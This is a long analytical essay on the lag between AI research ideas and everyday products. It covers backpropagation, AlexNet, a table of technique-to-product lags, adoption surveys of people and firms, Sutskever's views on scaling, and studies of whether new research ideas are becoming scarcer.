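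**Training techniques** had to improve too. By the late 1980s, researchers had found that adding layers often brought no benefit, though in theory it should have helped. One cause was the S-shaped curve, whose slope is never more than a quarter. The backward pass multiplies by that slope at every layer, so unless large weights compensate, the signal reaching a layer ten steps back is less than a millionth of its original size, and the early layers hardly learn. This is the vanishing gradient problem, and Schmidhuber writes that nobody fully understood it until 1991. Many practitioners were reassured by a theorem that a single middle layer, if it is wide enough, can approximate any continuous function, but the theorem doesn't show that such a network is easy to train.

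AlexNet's units used a much simpler rule, which outputs zero for a negative total and leaves a positive one unchanged. The rule's slope is exactly 1 for any positive total, so it doesn't shrink the signal. In a test, a small four-layer network using this rule reached the same error rate six times faster than one using a standard curve. To prevent memorisation, the team trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the photos and used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers for each training picture.

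It is hard to say how much credit these techniques deserve. Looking back, Krizhevsky and colleagues blamed the long delay on a lack of labelled data and computation, and thought researchers had been wrong to give up on training deep networks from a random start. But they also wrote that they couldn't have experimented with networks this large using the old curves. A sixfold gain in speed is equivalent to six times as many chips, so technique and computing power could partly substitute for each other. Most of the improvements they measured separately cut the error by about a point each, while the gap to the runner-up was 11 points.

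**Doubt among researchers** also held backpropagation back. Hinton recalled in the interview that support vector machines came to do better than backpropagation at reading handwritten digits, which had been its showpiece. In *Backpropagation*, a 2026 University of Houston radio episode, the mathematician Krešo Josić says Hinton's doctoral supervisor urged him to drop neural networks before they ruined his career. Around the time of AlexNet, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and others because it used a neural network and so, the reviewers thought, offered no insight into how to design a vision system.

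A small group carried on anyway. *How Small is Big Enough?* (Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez, 2024) describes how the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) supported it with fellowships, meetings and summer schools, though with little money. At the 2008 summer school, graduate students labelled most of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures that researchers could use to test a new design on a personal computer before attempting anything the size of ImageNet. One such trial was the test in which AlexNet's simpler units trained six times faster.

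The sceptics had some good evidence, since support vector machines were often the better choice with the chips and data of 2000. A reader commenting on Understanding AI's article argued that the conventional wisdom had been right, because AlexNet's components hadn't worked until somebody combined them.

Disbelief also can't explain much of the delay at the end. CUDA arrived in 2006 and ImageNet in 2009, and AlexNet won only three years later. Disbelief probably did more harm earlier, by discouraging people from assembling what the networks needed. Li said that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data", and a mentor told her that she had taken the idea way too far.

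### Which of these would delay a new idea today

The 16 years of obscurity are the part of the delay least likely to happen again. Linnainmaa's thesis was in Finnish, and control engineers and neural network researchers rarely read one another's work. A researcher today can put a paper online in English and have people testing it within days. Good work can still go unread among the tens of thousands of AI papers published each year, but it is easier to find than Linnainmaa's thesis was.

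Programming has become much easier too. Researchers used to work out the gradients for each new network design by hand, which Baydin and colleagues describe as slow and prone to error. Now researchers write only the forward pass, and tools such as PyTorch and TensorFlow compute the backward pass automatically.

A shortage of computing power would delay some new ideas but not others. A technique that runs on the same chips as current models could be used in existing data centres immediately and, if it worked, might reach users with the next model. An idea that needed a thousand times more computation than is now available would have to wait, as large networks did in the 1990s. An idea whose computation doesn't split into many small pieces might also have to wait, since graphics chips would give it little advantage.

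Data could be a problem for anything that can't learn from text or pictures on the internet. A robot that needed millions of recordings of people folding laundry or repairing pipes would be in roughly the position image recognition was in before ImageNet. Paying people to make the recordings might solve this, as paying people solved Li's problem, but it would take time and somebody would have to fund it.

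Belief is harder to judge. Neural networks were unfashionable in 2008 and are overwhelmingly fashionable now, so an idea that breaks with them might have as much trouble as they once did. Understanding AI warns against turning AlexNet's success into dogma about scale. Proving doubters wrong has also become more expensive. Hinton's students did it with two gaming cards, but training a leading model now takes tens of thousands of chips. Many ideas can still be shown to work in small, cheap experiments, as AlexNet's simpler units were on CIFAR-10, but one that worked only at full size would need a rich backer who believed in it before there was much evidence.

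## How long AI techniques take to reach everyday use

The thirty-year wait in the argument from old ideas is based on a single technique, backpropagation, and even that wait could be anywhere from nine years to more than fifty, depending on the dates chosen. Several other techniques have since gone from a research paper to a product that ordinary people use, so the argument need not depend on one case.

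### Seven techniques from paper to product

Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained a convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes in 1989, and the cheque readers of about 1995 used the same design. Everyday use on photographs came much later, in 2013, when Google released a photo search based on such a network. It let people find their own pictures of dogs or beaches without labelling them first.

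Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published long short-term memory (LSTM), a neural network for speech and text, in 1997. It processes a sequence one item at a time and stores useful information in a memory cell. The stored value stays almost unchanged from one step to the next, so the training signal can pass back through a long sentence without vanishing as it did in earlier networks. LSTMs won handwriting-recognition contests in 2009, and Google moved its voice search to them in 2015.

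Q-learning comes from Chris Watkins's 1989 doctoral thesis. A program learns by trial and error to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. If a move in a game earns nothing now but leads to a position where the best next move is worth 10 points, the program raises its estimate for the earlier move part of the way towards 10 (or a little less, since later rewards usually count for less). After many games, moves that set up a win have high estimates too. In 2013 the London laboratory DeepMind combined Q-learning with a convolutional network that learned to play Atari games from the screen image. Everyday uses are hard to find, but in 2018 Facebook described using Q-learning to decide which notifications to send.

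A team mostly at Google introduced the transformer in a 2017 paper that reported record scores in translating English into German. A transformer can process all the words of a training passage at once, while an LSTM has to finish one word before starting the next, so transformers make much better use of graphics chips. Google put one into its search engine in 2019, and ChatGPT, which is also built on a transformer, followed in 2022.

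Diffusion models make pictures by removing noise. Developers add random noise to photographs in many small steps and train a network to undo a step. Applying the network repeatedly to pure noise then produces a new picture. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the method in 2015. A Berkeley team got strikingly good images from it in 2020, and Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 brought it to the public in 2022.

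In learning from human feedback, people compare two outputs from a neural network and pick the better one. A second network learns to predict their choices, and the first is then trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip this way, from about 900 comparisons. By 2020 OpenAI had good results using the method to summarize text, and the company later used it to train ChatGPT.

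Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning is the newest of the seven techniques. The model writes out its working before it answers, and training rewards working that ends in a correct answer. The technique's starting date is debatable. In 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google trained a model on its own correct worked solutions, which is nearly the same idea. OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model of this kind, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe four months later, so if the technique dates from that paper, the product came first. Companies now keep more of their methods secret, so publication dates are a worse starting point than they used to be.

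| Technique | First published | First strong result | Everyday product | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 1989 | Postcodes, 1989 | Cheque readers, about 1995; photo search, 2013 | 6; 24 |
| LSTM | 1997 | Handwriting contests, 2009 | Google voice search, 2015 | 18 |
| Q-learning | 1989 | Atari games, 2013 | Facebook notifications, 2018 | 29 |
| Diffusion image models | 2015 | Realistic images, 2020 | Public image generators, 2022 | 7 |
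| Transformer | 2017 | Translation, 2017 | Google Search, 2019; ChatGPT, 2022 | 2; 5 |
| Learning from human feedback | 2017 | Text summaries, 2020 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 5 |
| Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning | 2022 | o1, 2024 | o1, 2024 | 2 |

The three techniques from before 2000 took about 24 years on average to reach everyday use, and the four since 2015 took just under 5, counting to the later product where a row has two. These averages alone don't show that the wait is now a fifth as long.

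### Six famous advances, and the age of their parts

An older list suggests the opposite trend. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, written around 2016 by the scientist and entrepreneur Alexander Wissner-Gross, gives the ages of the main algorithm and the main dataset behind each of six of the most publicised AI advances of the previous thirty years.

| Advance | Year | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
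|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level speech recognition | 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| Google's GoogLeNet recognises objects in photos | 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind matches human play on 29 Atari games | 2015 | 23 | 2 |

Wissner-Gross reported that AI advances came, on average, about eighteen years after the algorithms they used but less than three years after the datasets (the exact averages are 18.2 and 2.7). He concluded that a lack of data, rather than of algorithms, may have been holding AI back, and that good published algorithms often go unused until somebody collects the right examples.

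The average comes from only six cases, though. The algorithm lags range from 10 to 25 years, and leaving out a single case can move their average to anywhere between 16.8 and 19.8. He also picked the cases for their fame, so the list contains no algorithm that got its dataset and still failed. Most of the six are demonstrations, such as Deep Blue, which nobody used at home, so the 18-year average mostly measures the time to a well-publicized result rather than to a product.

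The algorithm lags on this list grow over time, from 10 years in 1994 to 23 in 2015, because all six algorithms date from between 1983 and 1992. This is some of the better evidence for the argument from old ideas, since AI seems to have relied on one productive decade of research until about 2015. The techniques behind ChatGPT and the image generators don't fit that pattern, however. Wissner-Gross guessed that the algorithms and hardware for passing standardised exams might already exist and need only the right data. Language models later passed such exams, but with a design that nobody had published when he wrote.

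### Slow ideas that have not arrived yet

The average time ideas take to reach products can seem to shrink even if nothing has changed. Suppose that in every year, half of new ideas take 5 years to reach a product and the other half take 30. By 2026, all the ideas of 1990 have arrived, and their average lag is 17.5 years. Only the quick half of the ideas of 2000 have arrived, since the slow half won't until 2030, so a table made in 2026 would show an average lag of 5 years for that year. The measured average would fall from 17.5 years to 5 between the ideas of 1996 and those of 1997, because the slow ideas of 1997 won't arrive until 2027.

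The table of seven techniques has this weakness. A method published in 2015 can't have a lag of more than 11 years by 2026. Geoffrey Hinton's capsules, groups of artificial neurons that he was sure about in 2017, belong to the same generation as the transformer and still have no everyday product. The table omits them and hundreds of other recent ideas that may be slow to reach everyday use or may be worthless.

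Doctors face the same problem in trials where some patients are still alive at the end. They record that each survivor lived *at least* so many years, and standard statistical methods can use that. Leaving the survivors out would make the treatment look deadly. Doing the same for AI would require a complete list of ideas, including the ones that failed, which nobody has.

Sorting by the year in which products arrive, as Edge's list does, avoids this difficulty but makes the average lag look too short when a field is growing. If researchers published the same number of ideas every year, the products of 2026 would come equally from 2021 and 1996, and their average lag would be the correct 17.5 years. But AI research has been growing. If the number of ideas doubles every ten years, 2021 produced about 5.7 times as many as 1996, so quick ideas outnumber slow ones among the new products and the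 average lag is under 9 years.

Even so, the argument from old ideas only holds if newer ideas also take about thirty years, and the short lags in the table show that they don't have to. Diffusion took seven years and the transformer took at most five. Quick arrivals aren't new either, as the cheque readers show. But nobody can tell from such a table what share of recent ideues reach everyday use quickly, or how many from the last decade are still on their way.

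### Every product contains something old

The lag also depends on which part of a product one dates. When ChatGPT came out in 2022, its transformer design and its training from human feedback were both 5 years old. The attention calculation inside the transformer was 8 years old, backpropagation was 36, counting from the 1986 paper, and the mathematical model of a neuron was 79. Backpropagation relies on the chain rule, which Gottfried Leibniz used in 1676, so the lag could be stretched to 346 years.

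Every complicated product has some very old part, so counting from the oldest part always gives a long lag. Counting from the newest always gives a short one, since engineers were presumably still finishing some of ChatGPT's code in the week before its release. It is more useful to ask which missing part delayed the product. By 2020 OpenAI had GPT-3, a very large transformer, but mostly programmers used it. It probably took both training from human feedback and a free web page with a box to type in to make it something for everybody. One could reasonably put ChatGPT's invention lag at two years or at five, but seventy-nine years is harder to defend.

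Wissner-Gross dated most algorithms from an ancestor and most datasets from their latest version. Watson's documents came partly from Project Gutenberg, a library of free electronic books that started in 1971. If he had dated Watson's data like an algorithm, it would have been forty years old, but he counted it as one year old because the collection was updated in 2010. GoogLeNet's arrangement of layers was new in 2014, but he counted its algorithm as 25 years old because convolutional networks were that old. This choice probably explains some of the sixfold gap between the ages of algorithms and data, but it is hard to say how much, because labelled pictures really were scarce before ImageNet.

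### From a working product to wide use

All of these are invention lags. The adoption lag runs from when a good product exists until a large share of the public or of firms uses it. The thirty-year story of backpropagation mixes the two lags, and so do many predictions.

Brooks described four time scales in an August 2026 essay. The first is the decade or two that a research idea needs to become a solid laboratory demonstration. A "gold rush" often follows, when tweaks to the same idea arrive every six months and everything seems to be changing at once. The second is hype, which can take months. Brooks noticed that no buses in San Francisco carried advertisements for AI agents in the middle of 2025, and that a year later it was hard to find an AI advertisement on a bus that was about anything else. The third is deployment at scale, which takes 20 years or more for software and longer for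 hardware. The fourth is reshaping the economy, which has taken more than 50 years of continuous deployment for technologies ranging from domestic electricity to container shipping.

His example for software is Linux, a free operating system that dates from 1991 and was modeled on Unix, which dates from 1969. Every computer science student had heard of Linux within five years, but Microsoft, a competitor, adopted it only in 2012. That date overstates the wait, because Android phones had run on Linux since 2008, and many websites had used it for years before that.

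Brooks's hardware example is stronger. He first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987. He rode in a forerunner of Waymo's driverless taxis in 2012, and had just ridden in a Waymo when he wrote the essay. The company has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a small fraction of the city's cars.

A reader commented that the cycles are getting shorter, and Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different. That is a fair warning, but it isn't evidence that the speed never changes. Chatbots have spread exceptionally fast, since people could use them with the phones and internet connections they already had. His twenty years may still hold for firms that have to reorganise their work around a piece of software, which is a bigger job than using a chatbot in a browser.

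In an earlier post, *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks describes an idea of his own that took thirty years to start working well enough for ordinary use. At a conference in St Louis in March 1985, he and two researchers from Toulouse, Raja Chatila and Jean-Paul Laumond, turned out to have invented the same method for robots to make maps. A robot that wanders around gradually loses track of where it is. When it recognises a place it has seen before, it can work out how far it has drifted and correct the whole route in between. Brooks had done no experiments, and he now says the geometry in his paper was much worse than his friends' version, which he calls "really quite bad". Two other researchers corrected both versions in 1986, and hundreds of people then spent twenty years making the method practical. Cheap graphics chips, which companies now make in bulk for deep learning, finally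 made it practical on a large scale.

The post is about deployment, but most of that wait was invention lag, because there was no good product to adopt. The wait also varied more than "thirty years" suggests. Robot vacuum cleaners that map a room with a laser went on sale around 2010, while mapping with an ordinary camera, as Brooks had proposed, took longer. The case supports the claim that some ideas need decades, and it shows how an idea from 1985 can become useful because of chips people bought for other purposes.

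### What economists found about slow adoption

Electric motors are the standard historical comparison. In his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David looked to the history of electricity to explain why computers hadn't yet done much for productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took about two more decades to reach half. The big gains in factory productivity came in the 1920s, some forty years after Edison's first stations opened.

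The motors worked well enough long before that, but factories had been built around steam. One large engine turned a shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine, so owners packed the machines close to the shaft on several floors. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but not much else. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let owners remove the shafts, use a single-storey building, and arrange the machines in the order the work required. That meant building a new factory, and few owners would tear down a good old one to do it.

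Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over nearly two centuries in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies spread faster, though countries differed widely. This figure isn't directly comparable with an adoption lag as defined here, because it runs from the invention, when there may not yet have been a good product, to the technology's arrival in a country, when only a few people may be using it. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up in how soon technologies arrive but falling behind in how heavily people use them.

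*AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues, 2024), by six senior people at Google, makes a similar point. It argues that AI could become a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity, but that this takes decades of further inventions, policy choices and effort, and is never guaranteed. It lists blockchain and nanotechnology among the candidates that have so far fallen short. Google has an interest in optimism about AI, which makes the paper's long timeline more notable. Computers are an encouraging precedent, because they helped to drive widespread growth in the late 1990s after years in which economists could hardly find their effect in the productivity figures.

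### How many people and firms use AI now

People took up chatbots extremely quickly by the standards of this history. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that generative AI reached nearly 53 percent of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. That figure must describe countries where use is high, since even a billion users would be only about an eighth of humanity. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates use AI, compared with less than 10 percent in many poorer countries. Those rates are estimated largely from computers running Windows.

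Many people who use AI use it only occasionally. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey, 51 percent of American adults didn't use chatbots and 24 percent used them daily. A poll by Ipsos (2026) with the research group Epoch AI found that 50 percent had used an AI service in the past week. That is higher than Pew's figure for regular use, perhaps because "AI service" covers more than chatbots. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August, 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 percent at least a few times a week, and 16 percent daily. Daily use was 44 percent in technology companies and between 8 and 17 percent in most other industries.

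Estimates of the share of firms using AI range from a quarter to nine-tenths, depending on the sample. The US Census Bureau asks a sample of all businesses with employees whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts the results, and Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, breaks them down by size of firm. Ramp, a company that handles business spending, counts how many of its customers pay for an AI product. The consultancy McKinsey asks managers about their organisations. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares these three measures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives in America, Britain, Germany and Australia by a team including economists from three central banks.

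| Who counts as using AI | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses that used it in the past two weeks | Sept–Oct 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| Those with 250 or more employees | October 2026 | 40.7% | Willison |
| Ramp's US customers that paid for it that month | September 2026 | 55.9% | Benaich |
| Firms in four countries, according to executives | Early 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
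| Organisations in McKinsey's survey of managers | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% | Benaich |

The Census figure is the best guide to the share of all American businesses that use AI, because Ramp's customers aren't typical and more than a third of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses pay for AI, which matches Ramp's figure and is about twice the Census Bureau's.

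Firm size explains much of the rest. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that 95 percent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but firms with 250 or more provide 56 percent of the jobs. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a study of the Census data from last winter, found that 18 percent of firms used AI, and that these firms employed 32 percent of workers. Of the firms that used AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions.

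Business use of AI is rising steadily. When the Census Bureau first asked in September 2023, only 3.7 percent of businesses used AI to produce goods or services. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, puts the figure at about 10 percent by late 2025. The Bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, and the share rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent less than eleven months later. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Census Bureau, 2026) reports that between 20 and 23 percent of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, slightly below the share eventually reached. If the recent pace continued in a straight line, half of American businesses would be using AI in late 2029, about seven years after ChatGPT. Electric motors took nearly forty years to reach half of factory power, but replacing a steam engine was a much bigger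 change for a factory than using a chatbot for emails is for a firm.

A short dip in these figures is weak evidence of a lasting decline. In September 2025 the investment company Apollo published a chart of Census data in which AI use among the largest firms had fallen from about 14 percent to 12. Willison found that under the new wording, the share in the same group rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to more than 40 percent in October. The next results will be harder to interpret, because an executive order requires the Bureau to ask businesses about "Super Intelligence" instead.

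AI takes longer to reach everyday use in some industries than in others. Bengio and colleagues report that AI coding assistants became widespread among programmers within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match doctors at diagnosis in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, training and integration into hospital routines, and experts expect self-driving vehicles to still be limited in 2030. Small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60 percent of the world's workers, may lack the money and expertise to adopt AI. But an industry can adopt AI slowly for one use and quickly for another. On the Census measure, 27.6 percent of American health care and social assistance businesses were using AI this autumn, a higher share than among businesses in general, presumably for paperwork far more often than for diagnosis.

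### Late profits or a crash

Most firms that have adopted AI have fitted it into the way they already work, much as factory owners once attached a big electric motor to the old shafts. Gallup found in May 2026 that 65 percent of employees in organisations with AI thought it had improved their productivity, but only 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done in their organisation. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years. Their forecast may be wrong, and employees were more hopeful about jobs than executives were.

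Slow adoption on its own delays profits, and later profits are worth less today. An investor who could earn 8 percent a year elsewhere should pay about $46 now for $100 that arrives in ten years. So if investors learned that the same AI profits would arrive ten years later than expected, AI shares would be worth less than half as much, even though nothing had gone wrong with the technology. A five-year delay would reduce their value by about a third.

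Whether slow adoption causes a market crash depends on what investors expected. It is no reason to sell if share prices already allow for twenty years of it, but the historical record is a good reason to worry if investors are counting on firms to reorganise by 2030. Debt makes delay more dangerous, because a company has to repay its lenders on schedule even if its customers are slow to use the product. Adoption figures don't show what investors assume, so they can't predict a crash by themselves.

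AI's abilities can keep improving while adoption is slow, though low revenue could slow that improvement by leading companies to spend less on compute. Slow adoption also means that existing systems have many uses firms haven't tried yet, so adoption could continue for years even if the models stopped getting better. General Electric came close to bankruptcy in the financial panic of 1893, when electric motors supplied almost none of the power in American factories. Those factories kept switching to electricity for another three decades.

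## Does the supply of new ideas decide what happens next?

Some critics of the argument from old ideas agree that today's AI products depend on decades-old research. But they say nobody can predict the next ten years from that, because the products of the 2030s will depend on ideas that researchers are publishing now or haven't had yet. On this view, a slowdown comes only if too few good ideas are on the way. James Somers came close to this view at the end of his 2017 article.

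This isn't necessarily good news. It is much harder to find out how many useful ideas remain than to look up the age of backpropagation, and some of the people who care most about the supply think it is too small.

### Sutskever's ages of research and scaling

Ilya Sutskever is probably the best-known of them. He built AlexNet with Krizhevsky and Hinton, co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist, then left to start Safe Superintelligence. By late 2025 the company had raised $3 billion and had no product for sale. That November he gave a long interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*.

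In his account, 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, when people tried many things and pursued whatever looked interesting. The age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025, give or take a few years. Companies had learned that a bigger network with more data and compute would reliably give a better model. They loved this, he said, because it was a low-risk way to spend money, whereas open-ended research might produce nothing.

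He thought the age of scaling was over and AI was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", for two reasons. First, pre-training, in which models learn to predict the next word, relies on a supply of text that will run out. Second, compute had already grown so much that another hundredfold increase would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything.

He thought scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room". Everybody had started doing the same thing, and there were now "more companies than ideas". In the 1990s, he said, researchers had pretty good ideas, but their computers were so small that they could only run tiny demonstrations, which convinced nobody. The history of backpropagation fits this account. He argued that there is now enough compute to test most ideas. AlexNet was trained on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more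 than 64, which he estimated were worth about two current ones.

Patel objected that people adopted the transformer because it kept working at larger and larger sizes, and asked how a small company with fifty ideas would know which one was the next transformer. Sutskever replied that his company had enough compute for research. He said its rivals raise far more money but spend much of it on serving customers and split the rest among many projects. Patel then cited estimates that OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than Sutskever's company had raised in total.

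Sutskever has an interest here, since his company needs investors to believe that a company with good ideas can beat rivals with more computing power. His opinion may also have changed with his job. Patel's earlier interview with him, when he was at OpenAI, has a chapter headed "New ideas are overrated", though the wording may be Patel's.

Sutskever gave value functions as an example of what a new idea might look like. During training, a reasoning model usually takes thousands of steps towards a solution and gets a grade only at the end, so it learns nothing until then. A value function estimates along the way how well the attempt is going, much as a chess player who loses a piece for nothing knows at once that the last few moves were bad. Sutskever expected value functions to make training more efficient, but he also said companies could get the same results without them, just more slowly.

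Sutskever thought the more basic problem was that models generalise far worse than people. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, without anybody grading each attempt. He took this as proof that a better way of learning exists, and said he had opinions about what it was but that circumstances made them hard to discuss. Any measure of the supply of ideas based on published research will miss ideas like his.

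Other researchers have left large companies for similar reasons. Yann LeCun, who built the cheque-reading networks, left Meta around the end of 2025 to found a company that works on world models. These learn to predict what will happen next in their surroundings, such as a cup falling when somebody pushes it off a table, instead of predicting the next word. Jerry Tworek, who had worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, left in January 2026 to do research that he said was hard to do there. A few departures can't measure the supply of ideas, but they suggest that the big laboratories were neglecting some ideas that experienced people believed in. Sutskever's $3 billion shows that investors will pay somebody to try such ideas.

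Language models have improved very quickly in the year since the interview, without any obvious replacement for the transformer. That counts against the claim that current methods had stopped working, if that is how Sutskever is read, but he had allowed that more scale would help. His longer-run claim, that the next large gains need ideas nobody has yet shown to work, is still untested.

### A simple model of how ideas arrive

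A small model helps illustrate what the supply of ideas can and can't explain, though nobody has measured the quantities in it.

Suppose researchers produce r useful ideas a year, and each idea takes L years to reach a working product. If L never changes, ideas reach products at the same rate as researchers produce them, whether L is two or two hundred.

Now let the lag change by L′ years for each year that passes, so that L′ is negative when waits are getting shorter. An idea published at the start of year t arrives at t + L. One published a year later arrives at t + 1 + L + L′. One year's worth of ideas therefore arrives over 1 + L′ years, and the arrival rate is

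r / (1 + L′).

If the lag falls by half a year each year, L′ is −0.5, so a year's worth of ideas arrives in six months and the arrival rate doubles.

Suppose the lag is 30 years for ideas published in 1985, roughly the popular story of backpropagation, and 5 years for ideas published in 2017, like the transformer, and that it falls steadily in between. It drops 25 years over 32 years, so L′ is −25/32, 1 + L′ is 7/32, and the arrival rate is 32/7, or about 4.6, times r. The ideas of 1985 arrive in 2015, those of 2001 arrive 17.5 years later in mid-2018, and those of 2017 arrive in 2022, so 32 years of research reaches the public in seven. If the lag then stays at five years, the arrival rate drops 78 percent in 2022, back to r, although researchers are just as productive as before.

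We can compare that boom with two other imaginary histories. In both, the lag is always 30 years. In the steady one, researchers produce ten useful ideas every year, while in the drought they produce only one a year after 1990.

| | Age of the ideas arriving at the start of 2015 | Arrivals in 2016 | Arrivals in 2021 | Arrivals in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady flow | 30 years | 10 | 10 | 10 |
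| Boom from a shrinking lag | 30 years | 46 | 46 | 10 |
| Coming drought | 30 years | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The ideas reaching products in early 2015 were thirty years old, but nobody could have predicted what would happen next from that alone. They would also have needed to know how many useful ideas researchers had published since 1985, and whether ideas were taking less time to reach products.

The model also supports part of the pessimists' case. A shrinking lag produces a one-off gain, because it can't shrink below zero. Cutting it from 30 years to 5 delivers 25 extra years' worth of ideas, and cutting it from 5 to zero could deliver only five more. If the recent boom came partly from shorter lags, some of it will end even if nothing goes wrong with research. Growth in the field would soften the decline. If the number of useful ideas doubled every ten years, researchers would have produced about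 nine times as many in 2017 as in 1985. Ideas would then arrive about twice as fast after the boom as at its beginning, but the arrival rate would still drop by 78 percent in 2022.

The short lags of techniques published since 2015 fit the boom, but they would also fit a steady flow of ideas with some slow ones still to come. The model also treats every idea as equally valuable and leaves out scaling, which can improve AI for years with hardly any new ideas.

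### Are new ideas getting scarcer?

In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the supply of new ideas by collecting 7,180,635 English-language computer science papers published from 1990 to 2025. They argue that each big success uses up the variety of ideas that researchers would have used to build the next one.

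They first measured how concentrated researchers' attention was. For each abstract, they picked out the ten words that best distinguished it from others, then counted how many of that year's papers each keyword appeared in. They summarised the spread with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is zero if every keyword is equally popular and approaches one if a few keywords take nearly everything. The figure hardly moved from 1990 to 2017, through an AI winter, the rise of the web and the deep learning boom of 2012. Then it rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years, roughly the difference in income inequality between Denmark and Italy.

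They also tracked where researchers went. They labelled each author each year as working in AI, systems or theory, according to where most of that year's papers fell, and counted a move whenever the label changed. Of 918,862 moves, 53.81 percent ended in AI. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because someone who alternates between AI and systems records one move in each direction, and people like that could put AI near half on their own. Since at most 46 percent of the moves can have started in AI, at least 70,000 more moves went in than came out. That is a real shift, but a modest one for 36 years. The labels are also crude, since papers on QR codes count as AI and papers on library science count as systems. (Lu and colleagues describe the typical newcomer to AI as mid-career, with the likelihood of moving highest at "age" 31.8. Their methods count age from a person's first publication,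 so if the figure is on that scale, these people are closer to retirement.)

Lu and colleagues count a noun in paper titles or abstracts as an idea once it appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years without doing so. The share of ideas that were new jumped after AlexNet in 2012 and again after the transformer in 2017, and fell back each time. The researchers modelled the number of living ideas with an S-shaped curve that rises towards a ceiling, multiplied after a certain date by a factor that shrinks by a fixed percentage a year. Each breakthrough raised the ceiling, but the number of living ideas then fell below it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. Growth since large language models took off already seems to be bending downwards, though they say it is too early to be sure.

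Lu and colleagues compare this with Tasmania. After rising seas cut the island off from Australia, its people lost bone tools, fishing and cold-weather clothing over the following millennia. In formal models, these losses result from the shrinking number of people to learn from. Using numbers to make the same complaint as Sutskever's about the air in the room, they argue that a huge research community could suffer a similar loss if everybody in it studied the same thing.

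The numbers for attention are more convincing than those for ideas. "Transformer", "attention", "diffusion" and "agent" were all in use in computer science before they took on their current meanings, so the most important ideas of the decade may never have been counted as new, though "Covid" presumably was. Lu and colleagues got the same results when they counted phrases instead of single nouns, which partly answers this objection, since "diffusion model" is more specific than "diffusion".

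The claim that each cycle ends in a steeper decline than the last has even weaker support. The fitted curve has six adjustable numbers for each period, but the period from 2012 to 2017 has only about six yearly counts, and a curve that flexible can pass close to almost any six points. After the turning date, the fit also allows the number of living ideas to fall below the S-shaped curve but never rise above it. Counts for the most recent years are likely to be low even without a real decline, because databases take time to add new papers and a noun needs a second good year to qualify.

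Even taken at face value, the findings don't show AI running short of ideas compared with the rest of computer science, because AI gained more new ideas than other fields after each breakthrough and lost fewer. Backpropagation was once an unfashionable idea that only a minority of researchers kept working on. If Lu and colleagues are right, the harm from concentration will appear later, when somebody needs another unfashionable idea and finds that hardly anybody has worked on it.

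Economists have a longer record of a related problem, the growing amount of research needed to keep a technology improving at the same pace. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, reports that doubling the number of components on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, the yield of a given amount of research has halved about every thirteen years. In the model, keeping r constant therefore means doubling the research effort every thirteen years. Chips kept improving through those decades because companies kept hiring. Progress became more expensive, but it would have slowed only if spending had stopped growing.

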